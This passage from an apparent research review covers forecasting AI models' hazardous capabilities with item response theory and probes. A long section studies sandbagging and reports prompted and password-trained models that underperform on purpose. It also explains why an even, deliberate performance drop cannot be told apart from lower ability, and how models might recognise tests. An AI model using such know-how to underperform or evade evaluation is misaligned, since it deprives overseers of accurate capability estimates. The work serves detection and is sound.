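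This use of a probe has a serious weakness, because evaluators need labelled answers from the model to train the probe, and they can already estimate the model's capability from those answers. If 160 training questions were well-matched Rasch items, they would give θ a standard error of about 0.16, much smaller than the probe's 0.5 in the example. Using the same answers to train the probe and to estimate θ would also count them twice.

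A prior from a probe makes more sense when the probe was trained on an earlier checkpoint of the same model. Such a prior could still be far wrong, as the damaged checkpoint in the study by Liu and colleagues shows. The extra term for individual items looks more promising, because even hundreds of answers to familiar questions may not show how a model will do on one unusual task.

No published study appears to have fitted either combination. *A Representation-Learning Item Response Model for Identifying Behaviorally Important Actions* (2026) adds a similar term to the Rasch model, but the term represents the actions of people taking a computer-based test. *JE-IRT* (2025) uses the text of the questions, rather than the test-taker's activations, in an IRT model. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* fits one 2PL model to both right-or-wrong answers and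 the probabilities that models assign to the correct option. This assumes that both kinds of response have the same expected value, which may not be true if one model answers immediately and another reasons first.

Lugoloobi and colleagues compared activation probes with a method based on item response theory (IRT) and text embeddings for choosing which of five models should answer each question. The probes gave a better balance of accuracy and cost. On the MATH benchmark, choosing with probes matched the best model's 92% accuracy at about 70% lower cost. The researchers didn't test whether combining the two methods would do better than using the probes alone.

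### Obstacles on hazardous tasks

Each model needs its own probe because the hundredth number in one model's activation has no fixed relation to the hundredth number in another's, and the activations may differ in length. RepCore addresses this by learning a separate translation for each source model, but each translation requires that model's activations and labelled answers. An IRT model can place a new AI model on its scale using a few dozen of the new model's answers and no internal access.

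The training labels also have to come from tasks like the one being predicted. For a dangerous capability that the model may not yet have, there might be no successes from which to calculate μ_true. Evaluators would then have to train the probe on safe tasks and hope that it transfers to the dangerous one. The trivia probes failed on GSM8K, so transfer isn't guaranteed even between two ordinary kinds of question.

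A low probe score may also mean that the model will refuse. Some of the models that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested replied "I don't know" to certain questions, which the researchers labelled as wrong answers. These questions had lower probe scores than the ones the models attempted and got wrong. The researchers suggest that the probe partly measures confidence. A probe trained with refusals labelled as failures could similarly learn to predict refusal.

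Activations may predict refusal better than they predict correctness. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, using activations improved predictions of whether a model would refuse or make up an answer by 7.4 percentage points over predictions based on the words of the question, more than twice the gain for correctness. The paper argues that this is because the model itself decides whether to refuse, so its activations must contain information about that decision at some point.

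A probe trained on data that counts refusals as failures would understate the model's capability, as does a short test scored the same way. Evaluators can instead label refusals separately and train the probe only on tasks the model attempted. If the model refuses every task of a certain kind, they have no attempts to train on, so they need a version of the model that rarely refuses.

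## Whether general ability predicts performance on hazardous tasks

Researchers have mostly tested these forecasting methods on ordinary tasks. For a safety decision, evaluators need to know whether a model's general ability also predicts its performance on hazardous ones.

### The test that would settle the question

A direct test would have four steps:

1. Estimate a new model's ability from non-hazardous tasks only.
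2. Publish a forecast, with an error range, of its success rate on a hazardous task that played no part in the fit.
3. Run the hazardous task on a version of the model that rarely refuses.
4. Check whether the forecast was closer than a simple guess, such as the best earlier model's score.

Researchers would have to repeat this for many models and tasks, because a single forecast can be right by luck. In a less strict version, they could estimate the hazardous task's difficulty from earlier models' results on it.

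No published study appears to have completed all four steps. Several come close:

- Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, compared hazardous-knowledge scores with general capability across 46 models, but didn't forecast a new model's score.
- Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) made real forecasts before the results existed. They were for the best agent at a given date, not for a particular model.
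- Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) measured new models' cyber skills but made no forecast from general ability. The same is true of UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). CAISI is the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.
- Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, tested 12 models on hazardous knowledge, resistance to misuse and the severity of their answers, but didn't use one to forecast another.

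BenchPress did predict hidden scores for new models, but the cyber benchmark CyberGym was only one of the 133 benchmarks in its table.

### Hazardous knowledge

Ren and colleagues built a general capability score from 14 benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K. The score is an average of the benchmark results, weighted to capture as much of the variation between models as possible. It captured 71% of the variation among 22 chat models. They calculated a separate score for 24 base models, which are not trained to act as assistants.

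They then measured the rank correlation between this score and results on tests of malicious use. In the original figures, a high score on WMDP counts as unsafe, so its correlations are negative. The table reverses the signs, so a positive number means more capable models did worse on safety.

| Test | Base models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biology | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| WMDP, chemistry | 0.88 | 0.86 |
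| WMDP, cyber | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| CyberSecEval 2, exploit test | 0.31 | 0.49 |
| HarmBench, biochemical requests | 0.54 | 0.04 |
| HarmBench, cybercrime requests | 0.50 | 0.07 |

General capability predicted hazardous knowledge well, as measured by WMDP's multiple-choice questions. It predicted results on the exploit test much less well. On HarmBench, the correlation almost disappeared in chat models, probably because those models had learned to refuse.

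With a correlation of 0.87, the typical forecast error is still about half the standard deviation in scores. If WMDP scores had a standard deviation of 12 points, the error would be about 6 points.

The correlation would probably be lower among frontier models. The models in the study covered roughly a thousandfold range of training compute, and it is easy to predict that a very large model will know more than a very small one. If general ability varied only a third as much among frontier models and the forecast errors stayed the same size, the correlation would fall from 0.87 to about 0.51.

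WMDP also resembles some benchmarks in the general score, which include multiple-choice exams in medicine and science, so part of the correlation may reflect skill at answering such questions.

Results on newer models show the same pattern for knowledge. Jin and colleagues tested 12 models on 3,773 biology and chemistry questions, of which 304 were specific to hazards and the rest covered the underlying science. The models ranked in nearly the same order on the 304 questions as on the full set, with a correlation of 0.93. The hazard-specific questions were harder, and accuracy on them was 3.8 points lower on average. But 265 of the 304 were about chemistry, so the result provides little evidence about hazardous biology.

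### Apollo Research's forecast for Cybench

Performance on hazardous agent tasks is harder to forecast than performance on knowledge tests. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to forecast it in February 2025. It first fitted a straight line to predict the best models' Elo ratings from their release dates. The ratings come from Chatbot Arena, where users compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Apollo then fitted an S-shaped curve to predict benchmark scores from the ratings.

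Apollo Research chose this approach after comparing six methods on past results for 38 models. It forecast performance on three agent benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, RE-Bench and Cybench. Cybench, which contains hacking challenges, is the clearest example of a hazardous task of the three.

Apollo Research forecast that agents with a basic set-up would score 55% on Cybench in January 2026, and that agents with the best available tools and prompts would score 66%. It expected the better-equipped agents to reach 90% by December 2026, with a 95% interval from April 2026 to April 2029.

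Claude Mythos Preview passed that mark by April 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the model solved all 35 Cybench challenges Anthropic ran, in all ten attempts at each. Cybench has 40 challenges, so the model would have scored 87.5% even if it had failed the other five.

The result came about eight months before the central estimate, at the start of the interval. A well-calibrated forecast would give a 2.5% chance of an earlier date. If another model had already passed 90%, the outcome was outside the interval.

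Apollo Research had warned that its forecasts might underestimate progress because it had fitted the curves mostly to models that improved through larger initial training runs, while newer models were also improving through reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. The forecast erred in the more dangerous direction, since a developer relying on it would have expected more time to prepare safeguards than it had.

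The intervals were also too wide to guide many decisions. For RE-Bench, Apollo Research expected agents to match human experts around December 2026, but the 95% interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033.

This result is weak evidence about forecasting from a short test, because Apollo Research had to predict general ability before predicting the Cybench score. The error could have come from that first prediction, so someone who already knew Mythos Preview's general ability might have made a much better forecast.

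### Claude Mythos Preview's cyber skills

Mythos Preview seemed better at hacking than its general ability would suggest. Epoch AI built a cyber version of its general capability index from about 15 benchmarks, most of which measure exploit development (turning a software flaw into a working attack). On this index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months).

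However, a model that is unusually good at everything will also be ahead of the trend over time on cyber tasks, so being ahead of that trend doesn't show that general ability is a poor predictor.

Mythos Preview was also ahead on Anthropic's own general index, which applies Epoch AI's method to hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. Anthropic calculated that its models had recently improved 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on which model marked the start of the recent period.

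When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 later in April, the company reported that Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above the trend line for Anthropic's earlier models. That line had been rising by about 13.6 points a year, so the gap equals roughly five months of progress. According to Epoch AI, the best models on the public index have improved at almost the same pace, 14 points a year.

On these numbers, a forecast based on the date would have missed Mythos Preview's cyber ability by about seven months, while one based on its general ability might have missed by only about two. The interval of 3 to 13 months includes the five months that general ability might explain, so there is no clear evidence of a leap specific to cyber.

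The comparison is rough because one trend covers only Anthropic's models and the other covers models from several developers. Anthropic's index may also include some cyber tests, which would make the two trends agree more. Anthropic says few benchmarks are hard enough to measure Mythos Preview precisely, so the model's general score has a wide error range.

The choice of cyber benchmark also matters. Scores on Cybench and CyberGym were close to the maximum, so these benchmarks couldn't measure how far Mythos Preview was ahead of GPT-5.5. Much of its lead came from newer and harder tests such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym. Some early comparisons also used an earlier version of Mythos Preview, which was about as good as GPT-5.5.

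Even a cyber index covers only part of what an attacker needs. Epoch AI found no benchmark that was still hard enough to measure how well models find unknown flaws in source code. Companies using Mythos Preview reported a much higher number of serious flaws than before, but they had also started spending much more on the search. In curl, which is heavily checked software that other AI tools had already searched, the model found only one flaw, a minor one. Mythos Preview's lead in exploit development therefore doesn't show that it had an equal lead in finding flaws.

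An index of software engineering skill might predict exploit development better than a general ability index, because exploit development is partly programming. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that Claude models tend to do better at software engineering than their general scores suggest. A forecaster could test whether the software index gives smaller prediction errors than the general one.

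### Kimi K3

Kimi K3, by contrast, seemed worse at cyber tasks than its general ability would predict. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, released the model in July 2026 and later published its weights. The Decoder (2026) reports that the model scored close to leading Western models on popular benchmarks but far behind them on cyber tasks.

UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, which has 41 tasks and gives credit for each stage of an exploit. It scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model on cyber tasks. Kimi K3 never reached the final stage, which gives an attacker control of the target. The best models reached that stage on 20 of the 41 tasks on average.

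In AISI's test of a 32-step attack on a corporate network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best US models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Its scores on popular benchmarks would have led a forecaster to expect much better results.

That doesn't necessarily mean general ability was a poor predictor. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3's mathematical skills were also far behind. Its scores on popular benchmarks may have overstated its general ability, for example because of training aimed at those benchmarks. A forecaster could check for this by including newer or less popular benchmarks in the short test.

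The ExploitBench result also shows that a model's average score may not indicate whether it achieved the most serious outcome. Kimi K3 earned nearly a third of the available credit without once achieving that outcome. If a danger threshold depends on that outcome, forecasters should predict it directly instead of predicting the average score.

### Removing cyberattack material from training

Moonshot tried to reduce one hazardous skill in its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training. It also trained a version with that material included and compared the two on its own test of exploiting real software flaws.

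| Model | Score | Score in logits |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | −0.69 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% | 1.45 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% | 2.25 |

The cuts doubled the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%, which is a drop of about 0.8 logits in the success rate. But the released model kept almost three quarters of the improvement over Kimi K3, measured in logits, so most of the gain in hacking skill didn't depend on the material that Moonshot removed. The gain probably came from better programming and reasoning, as we would expect if general ability predicts hacking skill.

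The released model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, within a point of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. A forecaster could tell from a general or coding index that the model was strong, but not whether its developer had removed the cyberattack material. If the removal did not affect ordinary scores, the forecaster would predict the same hacking score for the released and uncut versions, although their actual scores differ by 9.5 points. Researchers would need ordinary scores for the uncut version to check whether the removal affected them.

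Such a forecast would be too high for the released model, which is the safer mistake. It could be too low for a model given extra training on cyberattack material, which anyone who downloads an open-weight model can try.

The experiment may also understate what removing data can do. Maier (2026) notes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model has the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training. Leaving data out of the later training can't remove anything the base model had already learned. Removing the same kind of data before the initial training might have a larger effect.

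### Knowledge is only one step towards harm

*FUSE* divides the misuse of a model into three stages: the model knows something hazardous, its safeguards fail, and its answer is useful enough to act on. Even an accurate forecast of hazardous knowledge would cover only the first stage. Jin and colleagues measured each stage separately for 12 commercial models released over 41 months.

They estimated knowledge with IRT, using the Rasch model plus a guessing floor of 0.25. They calculated each question's difficulty from the proportion p of models that answered it correctly:

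b = ln((1 − p)/(p − 0.25))

If nine of the 12 models are right, p is 0.75 and the difficulty is −0.69. If four are right, the difficulty is 2.08. If three or fewer are right, the models have done no better than guessing and the formula no longer works, so the researchers set p to 0.251, which gives a difficulty of 6.6. One more wrong answer can therefore raise a question's difficulty from 2.1 to 6.6, which makes the difficulties of the hardest questions largely arbitrary.

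The ability estimates had standard errors of 0.09 to 0.16 logits. Despite the problem with the hardest questions, they ranked the models almost exactly as plain accuracy did, with correlations of 0.99 in biology and 1.00 in chemistry.

The researchers measured resistance to misuse by having an automated red-teamer pressure each model over five rounds of conversation in 298 scenarios. They measured severity by asking 200 open-ended questions and scoring only the answers in which the model complied. GPT-4o-mini scored both on a scale from 0 to 100. The table shows the rank correlations between the three measures.

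| Measures | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and resistance to misuse | 0.56 | 0.02 to 0.88 |
| Knowledge and severity | 0.47 | −0.22 to 0.85 |
| Resistance to misuse and severity | 0.33 | −0.28 to 0.78 |

With only 12 models, the intervals are so wide that the true correlations could be close to zero or quite strong. Noise in the severity scores probably weakens the correlations too. The 12 models' averages all fell between 69 and 78, and the scores GPT-4o-mini gave individual answers had a rank correlation of only 0.63 with those human experts gave.

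Comparisons between individual models are more informative. Claude Opus 4 scored 90 on resistance and DeepSeek-V3 scored 60, a gap that knowledge scores couldn't have predicted because the two models differed by only 0.01 logits in average knowledge.

Resistance to misuse is mainly a propensity, so a weak correlation between it and knowledge doesn't mean that one ability fails to predict another. The correlation between knowledge and severity bears more directly on whether one ability predicts another. But a forecast of what users could obtain from a released model has to include its safeguards.

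*FUSE* estimates this by multiplying the share of questions on which a model complied by the average severity of those answers. For example:

| Model | Complied | Severity | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | 69.6 | 69.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, counting empty replies as refusals | 82% | 78.0 | 63.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, counting only written refusals | 99% | 78.0 | 77.2 |

Claude Opus 4.8 scores much higher than GPT-3.5 Turbo on knowledge, by 1.7 logits in biology and 5.2 in chemistry, but it looks less dangerous when empty replies count as refusals. Those replies probably came from a filter outside the model. Without the filter, Claude Opus 4.8 could look more dangerous than GPT-3.5 Turbo, even though the knowledge scores would be the same.

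The scores are better for comparing models than for measuring absolute risk, because GPT-4o-mini rated severity about 18 points higher than the experts did. *FUSE* also leaves out long agentic tasks and anything a person would have to do in the physical world.

### Forecasting how much a model helps people

Whether a person can act on a model's help is a separate question, which researchers have so far answered only with human uplift studies. Vaccaro and colleagues propose forecasting the uplift ratio with a regression that uses a different set of benchmarks for each danger. A biology forecast might use tests of graduate-level biology and instruction following, while a cyber forecast might use programming and exploit tests.

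Estimating the weights in such a regression would require many trials of the same task with different models. The longest series in the review covers only three models. In one Anthropic trial on a biological planning task, the ratios were 2.5 for Claude Opus 4, 1.7 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 1.5 for Claude Sonnet 3.7. On a virology task, they were 1.97 for Claude Opus 4.5, 1.82 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.32 for Claude Sonnet 3.7. Claude Opus 4's ratio differed considerably between the two tasks, so their data can't simply be pooled.

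A common rule of thumb is to have at least ten results for each weight in a regression. A regression on five benchmarks would then need trials of about 50 models. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, so 50 like it would cost about $95 million, although several models could share one control group, which would reduce the total.

Scores on the benchmarks also tend to rise and fall together, which makes it hard to tell how much weight each benchmark should have. Using a single general index would solve this and require far fewer trials, but it would not show changes to one skill, such as the effect of Moonshot's cuts.

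Each trial also has to be large enough to give a reliable ratio. Suppose participants' scores have a standard deviation of half their average, and the true ratio is 2. A trial with ten people in each group would have a 95% interval of about 1.3 to 3.1, which is too wide to detect most of the differences between the Claude models. Narrowing it to about 1.8 to 2.2 would take 200 people in each group. Most of the studies in the review that report group sizes had between 4 and 25 people or teams per group.

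The ratio is hard to use when few people succeed without AI. If nobody does, it is infinite and can't go into an ordinary regression. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio as a sign of a new capability that needs the closest scrutiny, but it can also happen by chance. If 5% of people could complete a task unaided, a control group of 20 would have no successes about 36% of the time.

Finally, uplift on a safe proxy task would have to predict uplift on the real one. In their validation plan, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest accepting a proxy if the correlation is at least 0.25. A correlation of 0.25 would explain only about 6% of the variation in uplift on the real task.

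## What happens when a model underperforms on purpose

The forecasting methods described so far assume that a model tries to succeed on the test. If the model is sandbagging, a short test underestimates its ability, θ, and forecasts for hazardous tasks are too low. Whether evaluators can detect sandbagging from the answers depends on how evenly the model lowers its performance.

### An even drop looks like lower ability

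Suppose a model with ability θ answers every item as if its ability were lower by δ logits. Under the 2PL, its chance of success is

P = σ(a(θ − δ − b))

A model of ability θ that deliberately underperforms by δ has the same chance of answering each item correctly as an honest model of ability θ − δ. Any pattern of answers is equally probable from either model, so the answers contain information only about the difference θ − δ. Extra items make the estimate of that difference more precise but don't help determine δ.

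The table shows the chance of success on four Rasch items for a model with an ability of 2, depending on how it behaves. In the last column, the model deliberately fails about 35% of items, chosen at random, which gives the same expected score as the even drop.

| Difficulty (b) | Full effort | Even drop of 1.5 logits | Honest model with θ = 0.5 | Random deliberate failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
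| −1 | 95% | 82% | 82% | 62% |
| 0 | 88% | 62% | 62% | 57% |
| 1 | 73% | 38% | 38% | 48% |
| 2 | 50% | 18% | 18% | 33% |

After an even drop, an evaluator would forecast an 18% chance of success on another task of difficulty 2, although the model would succeed half the time if it tried. Random deliberate failures show up in the results because the model fails easy items too often for one that passes so many hard ones. No single value of θ produces that pattern under the Rasch model.

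A model could also hold back on only one subject, such as hazardous biology. Its biology score would then be low compared with its scores in other sciences. But missing training data would produce the same gap, so the gap is only a reason to investigate further.

### Measuring how odd a pattern of answers is

Person-fit statistics measure how improbable a pattern of answers is for a model with the estimated ability. One of them, l_z, starts with the log-likelihood ℓ, which is the sum of the natural logarithms of the chances of the answers the model actually gave. It then compares ℓ with its expected value:

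l_z = (ℓ − expected ℓ) ÷ standard deviation of ℓ

The expected value and the variance (the square of the standard deviation) are sums over all the items:

- expected ℓ = Σ [P ln P + (1 − P) ln(1 − P)]
- variance of ℓ = Σ P(1 − P)[ln(P/(1 − P))]²

Models A and B from the earlier four-item example show how this works. Both have an estimated ability of 0, but Model A passed the two easier items and Model B the two harder ones. The chances of Model A's answers were 0.82, 0.62, 0.62 and 0.82, and their logarithms add up to −1.35. For Model B the chances were 0.18, 0.38, 0.38 and 0.18, and the sum is −5.35. The expected value for an honest model is −2.28, with a standard deviation of 0.89. So

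- Model A: l_z = (−1.35 + 2.28) ÷ 0.89 = 1.0
- Model B: l_z = (−5.35 + 2.28) ÷ 0.89 = −3.5

A strongly negative value means the pattern is unusual. Four items are far too few for a real test, but the calculation is the same for hundreds.

Person-fit statistics, which flag unlikely patterns of passes and failures, work badly with adaptive tests because these tests mostly use items that the model is about equally likely to pass or fail. Every pattern is then nearly as likely as any other, so none looks odd. Evaluators can get around this by adding some easy items. A model answering as well as it can, with a 95% chance of passing each of ten easy items, will fail three or more of them only about 1% of the time.

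An odd pattern in a model's test results can come from leaked questions, refusals or gaps in the training data, so it doesn't by itself show that the model underperformed on purpose.

### An audit of models told to be cautious

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested l_z on 196 items from HarmBench, where a refusal counts as a pass. They used system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, to tell models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. Some prompts applied to every item, some only to the type of harm on which the model was weakest ("targeted"), and some only when a trigger phrase appeared ("triggered").

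The researchers flagged any run whose l_z was below −0.87, and 10% of 171 ordinary models also fell below this cutoff. A standard bell curve would put the 10% cutoff at −1.28, so evaluators should set it using scores from real models.

| Scope of the extra caution | Runs flagged by l_z | Change in estimated θ |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted | 28 of 31 (90%) | +0.24 to +0.35 logits |
| Triggered | 29 of 30 (97%) | +0.24 to +0.35 logits |
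| Every item | 11 of 31 (35%) | +1.69 logits (median) |

Uniform caution was harder to detect, as the formula for an even drop would suggest. The l_z test flagged about a fifth of uniform runs when the prompt gave a plain instruction or assigned a persona, but 70% when it gave the model an incentive. In a check with the plain instruction, 100 items gave almost the same results as 196. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues didn't report results for tests as short as the ten-item adaptive ones in the same paper.

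A second check re-estimated each model's ability from 40 items and compared it with a past estimate for the same model. It flagged 84% of the runs with uniform sandbagging. Together, the two checks detected 94–97% of sandbagging runs in every scope. If an evaluator investigates every flag from either check, the false-alarm rate is at least 10%, the rate for l_z alone. If two of 100 models sandbagged selectively, l_z would flag about two sandbaggers and ten honest models.

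The detection rates are good, but the audit didn't test whether a model was hiding a capability. The prompts asked for more caution on a test that rewards refusal, so the models' estimated θ went up. A model that hid its knowledge of pathogens would get a lower θ on a knowledge test, and its pattern of answers might be different. To test this, researchers would need models that are known to have the knowledge but give wrong answers on purpose.

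The comparison with a past estimate also doesn't work for a new model, which has none. An evaluator could compare it with the developer's previous model instead, but this can fail too. Suppose the previous model had an ability of 1, and the new one has an ability of 2.5 but deliberately underperforms by 1.5 logits. The new model's estimate is then also 1, so the developer appears to have made no progress.

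Saved answers can also help an evaluator check that the model behind a commercial interface is still the one they tested. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected answers to 500 items from each of 16 services and matched them to earlier answers. They correctly identified 13 of 14 distinct models. On one service, results for 33.6% of TruthfulQA items differed from those two months earlier, when ordinary variation would explain only about 2%.

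### Scores below chance

Psychologists who suspect that someone is faking an impairment sometimes use a forced-choice test with two options per question. A person who can't remember any of the answers should get about half right by guessing, and would get 35 or fewer right out of 100 only about 0.2% of the time. A score that low suggests that the person knows the answers and is avoiding them. Few people who fake an impairment score below chance, so a score at or above chance doesn't rule out faking.

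In *Below-Chance Blindness*, Cacioli (2026) tested whether three small language models would score below chance when told to underperform deliberately. Each model answered 500 MMLU-Pro questions in each of four subjects. The questions had ten options, so guessing would give 10%. None of the 12 combinations of model and subject scored below 10%, and the lowest score was 15.6%.

Two of the models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Phi-3.5-mini, mostly ignored the instruction. Llama-3-8B followed it by favouring certain answer positions, choosing option E 32% of the time and option F 26%. On physics questions whose correct answer was E, its accuracy rose by 33 percentage points.

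The models didn't score below chance when told only to underperform, but this wasn't always because they lacked knowledge. When Cacioli told them to choose the least likely answer, Qwen scored as low as 2.4% and Phi as low as 3%, so both could avoid correct answers.

In a follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), Cacioli rotated the answer options to check whether Llama-3-8B preferred certain positions or the answers in them. The model chose E about half the time both before and after the rotation. With the rotated options, its accuracy was 72.1% when the correct answer was at E and 4.3% when it was at A, compared with 38% overall when it answered honestly.

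The main test Cacioli planned in advance was inconclusive. It required the model to choose the same letter on more than half of the questions after the rotation, but the model did so on only 37%. The evidence for a position preference comes from the overall distribution of the model's answers.

Evaluators can easily check for such a preference, since they need only the answer letters a model chose. But only one model showed it clearly, and nobody knows how often the check would wrongly flag a model that isn't underperforming on purpose. A more capable model might underperform without favouring any answer position.

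Checking for below-chance scores can miss deliberate underperformance on tests of dangerous capabilities. A model that lowers its score from 80% to 50% on four-option questions hides much of its ability but still scores far above the 25% expected from guessing. On most agent tasks, guessing almost never succeeds, so a score can't be meaningfully below chance.

### Changes during a test

Evaluators can also look at the order of a model's successes and failures, which standard IRT scoring does not use. *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, 2025) studies an idealised agent that benefits from dangerous actions. Each action adds to a danger score, and the evaluator shuts the agent down if the total reaches a limit during the test. An agent that stays below the limit can act freely afterwards.

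The researchers proved that, under certain conditions, the best strategy for such an agent is to hold back as its total approaches the limit. In their simulation of a 50-task test with a lenient limit, the agent chose the most dangerous action for the first five to ten tasks and then mixed in safer ones. With a strict limit, it switched sooner.

If the tasks come in random order, a model that isn't sandbagging should succeed at a roughly constant rate, apart from any learning during the test. Dyer and colleagues built a statistical test that uses a sequence of scores to distinguish sandbagging from incompetence, but they tried it only in simulations. Their simulated agent also has information about how the evaluator scores it and where the limit is. A real model may have neither piece of information, and may underperform from the start.

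### An auditing game

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether skilled auditors could identify sandbagging models. A red team prepared five models and fine-tuned two of them to underperform unless the prompt contained a password, which let the researchers confirm that the capability was still there. One underperformed on many kinds of task and the other only on hacking challenges. The remaining three models were honest, although two had harmless but unusual habits that might arouse suspicion.

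A blue team of three or four people then had 160 person-hours to find the sandbagging models. They could read transcripts, try different prompts and use activation probes, but they couldn't train the models. They classified only one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three honest models and judged only one model safe to deploy, the one that underperformed broadly.

In a second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and could fine-tune the models. This time they classified two of the five correctly, including the broad sandbagger. The table combines results from the game with analysis the researchers did later, when they knew which models were which.

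| Method | Sandbagging models | Honest models |
|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts | Some suspicion of the narrow sandbagger, none of the broad one | Frequent false alarms |
| Trying different prompts | Small, inconsistent gains | Gains of similar size |
| Deception probes | High scores for the broad sandbagger, no useful signal for the narrow one | False alarms caused by harmless habits |
| Fine-tuning on one correct demonstration | Full recovery for both | Some gains of ten points or more |
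| Training the model not to refuse | No recovery | No gains |

The deception probes were linear classifiers trained to tell whether a model was playing an honest or a dishonest character from its activations. They were the most useful method in the first phase, but the team didn't trust them enough to rely on them. After the game, the researchers trained probes on examples of sandbagging itself, but these did no better.

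The game had only five models and one team of auditors, too few to estimate detection rates reliably. The red team also trained the models directly to underperform, so the models didn't need to reason about it. A model that has to work out for itself when to underperform might leave more evidence in its written reasoning.

### Recovering the hidden capability

Fine-tuning was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. For each type of task, the researchers trained the model repeatedly on a single correct solution written by a stronger model. After this training, the broad sandbagger did better than it did with its password. The narrow sandbagger improved by about 35 percentage points on the hacking challenges, compared with only 13 when given the password.

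Some of a model's gain after fine-tuning can come from ordinary learning, so the gain doesn't measure how much the model was holding back. One honest model gained ten points on GPQA Diamond. Most models reached nearly 100% at tic-tac-toe, where the opponent always played the same way and a model could win by copying the demonstration. An evaluator who treated every large gain as proof of sandbagging would accuse honest models.

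The reason for the gain matters less for a safety forecast. If training on one demonstration is enough to raise a model's score, a determined attacker with access to fine-tuning could probably raise it too. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend using such training to remove possible sandbagging, even when evaluators can't tell whether it occurred.

This training is harder to do for the hazardous tasks that evaluators most want to forecast, because it requires a correct demonstration, and an expert would have to write one for a task that no model has completed. Training on a safer task instead may not work. A science demonstration raised the broad sandbagger's score on hacking challenges by 17 points, but demonstrations from other tasks barely raised the narrow sandbagger's hacking score. A model that hides only its most dangerous skill would be more like the narrow sandbagger.

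Real sandbagging may also be harder to remove than the sandbagging in the game, where the models had only learned to respond to a password. A model with its own reasons to underperform might resist training.

Taylor and colleagues also tried to recover hidden capability by adding random noise to the weights of the two sandbagging models. The best score at any noise level was about 9% above the original on tasks where the models were sandbagging and about 4% above it on other tasks. The difference between these gains is too small and inconsistent to identify a sandbagger.

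In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) recorded the activations of attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between tokens, in four models. They took recordings both when the models were told to answer correctly and when they had an incentive to answer wrongly. Heads whose activations normally varied together did so less when the models were sandbagging, or underperforming on purpose.

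The researchers then switched off the heads that had changed most. This recovered more of the hidden performance than switching off the same number of random heads, and reduced honest accuracy by at most 1.25 percentage points. But they found these heads by comparing honest and sandbagging answers from the same model. An evaluator testing a new model may not have answers known to be honest.

### Detecting whether a model recognises a test

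A model that underperforms only during evaluations has to recognise them in some way, so evaluators might look for this recognition, known as evaluation awareness, in the model's activations. Evaluation awareness alone doesn't show that a model is sandbagging, since a model can recognise a test and still perform as well as it can.

Such a method is hard to check because researchers rarely know whether a model has recognised a particular test. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) dealt with this in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* by training Qwen3.5-27B to include a special symbol in its answer whenever it recognised an evaluation. They also trained it not to mention evaluations in its reasoning. They then tested whether they could use its activations to predict the symbol before it appeared.

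The best of ten linear probes, each trained on the original model, had a median AUROC of 0.661 across four sets of prompts. If its scores follow bell curves of equal width, this probe would detect only about 24% of cases at a 10% false-alarm rate. Even that may be optimistic, because the probe was chosen after the results were known.

The median also hides large differences between the four sets:

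| Prompts | AUROC of the best probe |
|---|---|
| BBH | 0.850 |
| WildChat, real users' conversations | 0.794 |
| Triggers, prompts designed to suggest a test | 0.527 |
| EvalAwareBench, a test of evaluation awareness | 0.512 |

The high figure for BBH is misleading. The first word of each BBH prompt predicted the symbol with an AUROC of 0.973, so a probe could do well there without detecting awareness. On the two sets designed to study evaluation awareness, the probe did no better than chance.

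Two other methods gave similar results. One, which translates activations into likely words, had a median AUROC of 0.717. The other, which uses a second copy of the model to answer questions about the activations, reached 0.632. All these results come from one model, and the symbol is only a proxy for awareness.

Use of the symbol also depended heavily on the question format. It appeared in 99.7% of answers to MMLU, which is multiple-choice, but in only 5% of answers to HarmBench. If other models recognise tests in the same way, they may easily recognise multiple-choice tests of hazardous knowledge such as WMDP. A short test of such questions would then give a sandbagging model a clear signal to underperform.

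### Reading the model's reasoning

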